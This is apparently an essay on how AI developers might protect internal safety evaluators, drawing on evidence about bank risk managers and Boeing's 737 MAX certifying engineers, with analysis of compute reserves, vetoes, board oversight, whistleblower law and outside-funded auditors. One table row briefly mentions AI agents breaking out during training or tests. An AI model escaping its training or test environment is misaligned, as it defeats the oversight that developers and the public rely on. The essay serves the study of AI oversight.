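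Safety may help developers hire more than it helps them sell. Olson attributes some of Anthropic's efficiency to a "mission-obsessed culture". Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by Zeki, which tracks where AI researchers work, that a quarter of those who left DeepMind over the previous year went to Anthropic, more than to any other company. They may have gone for the pay or the rising value of Anthropic's shares. But Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that developers fear their staff will conclude they work for the bad guys, because the developers would then struggle to keep and recruit the people they need.

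That fear gives hard-to-replace researchers some power over their employer, but the power is limited. About 600 Google employees opposed classified military work, but only a few are known to have resigned over it, so Google could sign the contract without losing many of the people it needed.

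## What protects a team that earns nothing?

Most members of a safety team can be replaced, so they need protection that works even when managers don't want it to. Banks and aircraft makers have employed people to say no for much longer than AI developers, and there is good evidence about how those people fared.

### Risk managers in American banks

A bank's risk managers bring in no money. Their job is to stop traders and lenders from making bets that earn steady profits for years and then cause an enormous loss. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) examines whether banks that gave these managers more standing did better in the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

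The study covered 72 listed American banks, holding 78% of the banking system's assets, and scored each on six facts, mostly from its public filings. Four were about the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer ranked as an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were about the board's risk committee: whether any independent member had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average. The study used a standard statistical method to combine the six into one index. It measured danger by tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in each year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%.

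Banks with a higher index before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits during it. Tail risk was about 11% lower for each standard deviation on the index, roughly the gap between an average bank and one stronger than five in six of the others. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself in different years between 1995 and 2010. In that comparison the difference was 13%, enough to reduce an average fall of 4.7% to about 4.1%.

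The effect is modest, and the risk managers may not account for all of it. Comparing a bank with itself over time rules out a lasting culture of caution, but a bank that becomes more cautious may promote its risk managers and cut its risks at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that this couldn't explain the whole result. But they don't show how the risk managers helped. Once they properly adjusted for size, they found no clear evidence that banks with stronger risk managers held fewer of the mortgage securities that set off the crisis.

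By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, including those that lost the most, so appointing one was evidently not enough. The officer was among the five best-paid people in only about a fifth of the yearly records. The index doesn't show whether any of these officers could block a trade.

Two other findings are discouraging for AI developers. The banks whose share prices fell most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in the years that followed, and didn't strengthen it any more than other banks did. So a scare may not make a company listen to its evaluators for long. Banks with strong risk managers also earned their shareholders higher returns only during the crisis, not in ordinary years. If an AI developer's investors behave the same way, they will give it little credit for strong evaluators until something goes wrong.

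### Engineers who certified their employer's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to review every new Boeing design in full, so it relies on Boeing employees to do much of the work on its behalf (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Unlike AI evaluators, these engineers had authority delegated by the government to approve designs. But Boeing paid them, and its managers wanted to deliver aircraft.

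Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of faulty data about its angle to the airflow. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which its Democratic majority published in 2020, shows that Boeing's certifying engineers had noticed the danger. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight, a certifying engineer raised the problem of faulty readings, but colleagues discounted it. Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor.

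The certifying engineers didn't always argue for caution. In 2013 one agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have meant more certification work and pilot training. Another let Boeing postpone repairing a cockpit warning that didn't work on more than 80% of the aircraft. A company doesn't need to threaten engineers who have come to see a problem the way it does, much as BRE's technicians came to see fire tests the way their clients did.

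Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* also reports that about a third of respondents to a November 2016 Boeing survey, which covered several types of airliner, felt "potential undue pressure" from managers over safety approvals. AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary* puts the 2019 figure at 44% of the safety engineers surveyed. In a 2021 FAA survey, 35% of the employees interviewed raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Aviación al Día's *FAA probing whether Boeing employees being pressured* (2021). The surveys asked different questions, so they don't show a trend, and there is no similar survey from a company under less commercial pressure to compare them with.

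Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) cites the House committee's finding that pressure to compete with Airbus led Boeing to cut costs and protect the aircraft's schedule. After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave the chief project engineer shares for keeping to the production schedule. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that this kind of reward will cause problems.

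Boeing later moved the certifying engineers into a separate reporting line. The FAA's 2024 *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, which drew on more than 250 interviews, concludes that the change reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the ranking used to decide whom to lay off temporarily. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. A supervisor who set an engineer's pay could also take part in the yearly audit of that engineer's work for the government.

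The panel also described Boeing's human factors specialists, who study how pilots use a cockpit. Their cockpit work was "the gold standard" when they worked closely together in Seattle, but their influence declined after Boeing reorganised, dispersed and cut the group and moved the company's headquarters elsewhere. Boeing is now rebuilding the group. OpenAI gave good reasons for dividing Preparedness by subject, but Boeing's experience suggests that a dispersed speciality can lose influence even if nobody intends it to.

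The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, 2024). Penalties have been a weaker remedy. The agency proposed fining Boeing $1.25 million, partly for pressuring certifying staff in South Carolina (Werfelman, *FAA Says Boeing Pressured Agency Designees*, 2020). That is a small fraction of the price of one Boeing airliner, which sells for tens of millions of dollars.

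### Reserving computing power

Reserving computing power for a team protects it from the daily competition for chips, but this protection can easily fail, as OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team shows. A developer could make a firmer promise by specifying which pool of computing power it covers and what counts as safety work, and by letting an outsider check the figures each quarter.

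Protecting one team's funding can shift cuts to other teams, even when the promise is kept. When American law protected the FDA's spending on drug reviews, other programmes had to compete for what was left. In an AI developer, a fixed share for safety research might come partly from the budget for welfare research, which has fewer defenders.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is looser. Its signatories, who include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commit to giving the staff who manage severe risks appropriate people, money, information and computing power. The code sets no percentage, which avoids an arbitrary number but leaves the team to argue over what is appropriate with managers who also want the computing power.

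### Holding a veto

A team with authority to block a release doesn't need to persuade anyone, but it still has to know what it is approving. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the removal didn't learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

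Whoever holds a veto also has to be willing to use it. The FAA had the legal authority to ground the 737 MAX and earned no revenue from selling aircraft. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix to the MCAS flight-control software, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and the second crash came three months later.

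Authority and computing power can partly replace each other, and a simple calculation shows when. Suppose one safety team has a fixed 10% of a developer's computing power but can only give advice. Another has 3% and can veto any release. Suppose also that each 1% pays for one round of tests, and each round has a 20% chance of exposing a particular hidden fault. The chance of finding the fault is

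1 − 0.8ⁿ

where n is the number of rounds. The larger team finds it 89% of the time, and the smaller team 49%.

The smaller team stops every faulty model it finds, which keeps 49% of these faults from reaching customers. The larger team finds 89% of them but relies on managers to act on its warnings. It prevents more faults than the smaller team only if managers act on more than about 55% (49/89) of those warnings.

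Managers are more likely to act on a warning when doing so causes little delay. If they act on 95% of warnings about faults that engineers can repair in a day, the larger team prevents 85% of those faults, far more than the smaller team. If they act on only 20% of warnings about faults whose repair would delay a launch by months, the larger team prevents 18% of them, and the smaller team prevents a much larger share.

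| Failure | 10% of computing power, advice only | 3% of computing power and a veto |
|---|---|---|
| A fault that the first tests expose but that is costly to fix | Finds it, but managers may launch anyway | Finds it and stops the launch |
| A hidden fault that is cheap to fix | Probably finds it, and managers fix it | Misses it about half the time |
| A hidden fault that is costly to fix | Probably finds it, but managers may launch anyway | Stops the launch if it finds the fault, about half the time |
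| A vague worry that no test confirms, as with GPT-4o | Can only argue | Can hold the launch if it is willing to defend a hunch |
| Agents that break out during training or tests, as in the attack on Hugging Face | May have studied the risk in advance | Has no say until somebody wants to release the model |

The calculation overstates how well both teams would do. It treats each round of the larger team's tests as independent, but tests that miss a fault once will often miss it again. It also assumes that the smaller team's members always use their veto. If they expect to suffer for using it, as many of Boeing's engineers did, and use it only half the time, they prevent 24% of hidden faults.

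Extra computing power also helps a team more when it has little. Three more rounds of tests would raise the smaller team's chance of finding a hidden fault from 49% to 74%, but the larger team's only from 89% to 95%. A developer with a well-equipped advisory team would therefore probably gain more by giving it authority than more computing power.

### Who can reach the board?

A company can also let a team report its findings directly to the board, bypassing the executives. Banks whose boards had active, experienced risk committees scored higher on Ellul and Yerramilli's index, but the index doesn't isolate the committees' contribution.

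Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the Boeing factory that assembled the 737 MAX, asked his superiors in 2018 to stop production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. He retired that summer. In February 2019 he wrote to every member of the board, and none of them answered. The second crash came less than three weeks later. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash, so a reply might not have prevented the second. But the directors could have looked into his concerns with very little effort.

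Anthropic's protection is mostly at board level. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one special share, which pays the trustees nothing but lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* says the trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in 2023 that the trust couldn't remove the chief executive or any other employee, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no direct power to do so in the prospectus. Since the trustees' main power is choosing directors, an evaluator with an alarming result would need those directors to act for her.

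The trust's majority may also be insecure, because in a dispute with the founders the trustees could be sure of only three of the board's seven votes. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust chooses three directors and the other shareholders choose three, with the founders holding a majority of those shareholders' votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but that person can't join or leave the board without the consent of a nominating committee that the founders will probably control. Head Topics republishes other outlets' work, so its account needs some caution, but it fits KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which reports that Nasdaq exempts companies like Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee and that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

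These arrangements protect Anthropic's safety staff much better from shareholders than from the founders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the company's warning that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". The founders can make such decisions because ordinary investors can't overrule their 50.1% of the votes. But the founders also have a financial stake. Each held more than 240 million shares at the end of September, worth about $20 billion at the listing price. They have promised to give 80% of their holdings to charity, which would still leave each of them about $4 billion.

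Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL names two members: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan knows an industry in which a bad test result can stop a product, but a part-time committee depends heavily on what executives choose to show it.

OpenAI's arrangement gives outsiders a more direct say over releases. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh a public purpose alongside profit, but set conditions. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and must keep a Safety and Security Committee that can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the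 company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors. The conditions require only two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board. The foundation owned about 26% of the company when the deal closed and pays for its charitable work out of that wealth, so halting a valuable model could make the foundation poorer. Anthropic's trustees don't have this conflict, but they lack comparable power over a release.

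It isn't clear how often the OpenAI committee uses its authority, or whether it had any part in shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI says only that a review "may" happen, so an evaluator can't rely on one.

### Staff who speak out

Boeing had a confidential reporting system called Speak Up, and the expert panel found that employees distrusted its promise of anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. But managers with power over pay and promotion could also be asked to investigate safety reports from their own staff, which made some employees hesitate to report. In a survey Boeing commissioned after the crashes, 24.1% of the certifying staff who answered expressed some concern about retaliation for reporting interference, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*. AviationPros reports that in the same survey, 49% said interference had eased, 45% saw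 no change and 6% thought it was worse.

A California law, SB 53, has given AI safety staff more specific protection since January 2026. If employees who assess or manage the most serious risks report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager who can investigate it, the developer may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and regularly inform their directors about these reports. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

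That last rule matters most because employers rarely say they are dismissing somebody for raising a concern. A court can examine a dispute like the one over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers, but it can do much less about an evaluator being passed over for promotion, which is the form of retaliation that Boeing's engineers had most reason to fear.

The law's protection for reports of danger covers threats such as an accident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. That provision would not protect a welfare researcher who thinks her employer is ignoring a model's distress, or an economist whose pessimistic paper is never published.

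### Finding someone else to pay

Somebody other than the developer could pay for evaluations, as a central fund did for Gujarat's auditors and the British government does for public weather forecasts. Some AI testing already works like this, including that of the UK's AI Security Institute, which taxpayers fund. METR relies mainly on donations and has said it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. But developers also hire commercial testing firms, which are in much the same position as BRE was.

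An outside payer removes the fear of losing a client, but the evaluator still needs the developer's permission to see the model. The FAA's experience suggests that this kind of dependence can be just as damaging. Congress and taxes on flying pay for the agency, yet its managers overruled their own experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to the House committee, as quoted by Axios. The 2024 panel heard similar accounts from FAA staff. The FAA relies on manufacturers' engineers to understand their aircraft, which leaves it in a weak position to disagree with them.

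Embedded evaluators are meant to solve the problem of access. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI developers, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and OpenAI at least partly kept that promise in November through agreements with METR and three other assessors. It is harder to tell how far Anthropic has carried out its pledge.

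Boeing's certifying engineers were a kind of embedded evaluator, and their case shows how embedding evaluators can fail. They saw almost everything, but they depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers. METR's staff would have more freedom if someone other than the developer paid them and the developer couldn't remove them for an unwelcome finding. They would also need the right to publish their conclusions without the developer's approval, except for details that would help an attacker.

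Money could become a problem again under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. They promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it isn't clear how many of the six have appointed an auditor. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, those auditors will have the same reason to please their clients as the auditors who under-reported pollution in Gujarat.

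### What the law can compel

Legal duties are harder for a company to drop than voluntary promises, which last only as long as the company wants to keep them. That was the trouble with Anthropic's pledge to pause. California's SB 53 protects staff and also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. A team whose duties appear in that framework has some legal backing if managers ignore it. But the company writes the framework and can revise it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

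The maximum penalty in California is $1 million for each violation. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about six and a half minutes at its October run rate. A lawsuit can hurt a company far more than the fine, through legal bills, bad publicity and the internal messages that a court can make it hand over. New York's RAISE Act will add a requirement to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

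European rules carry larger financial penalties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue. For Anthropic, which had revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025, the limit in 2026 is about $138 million, and it will be several times higher in 2027. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Developers that sign the code of practice must generally also use independent evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or can show that the model is similar to one already found safe.

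None of these laws gives a developer's own evaluators a veto. But the Commission's power to close the European market could give those evaluators the kind of influence that Pfeffer and Salancik describe, if the Commission asks to see test results and doesn't accept a well-written report instead.
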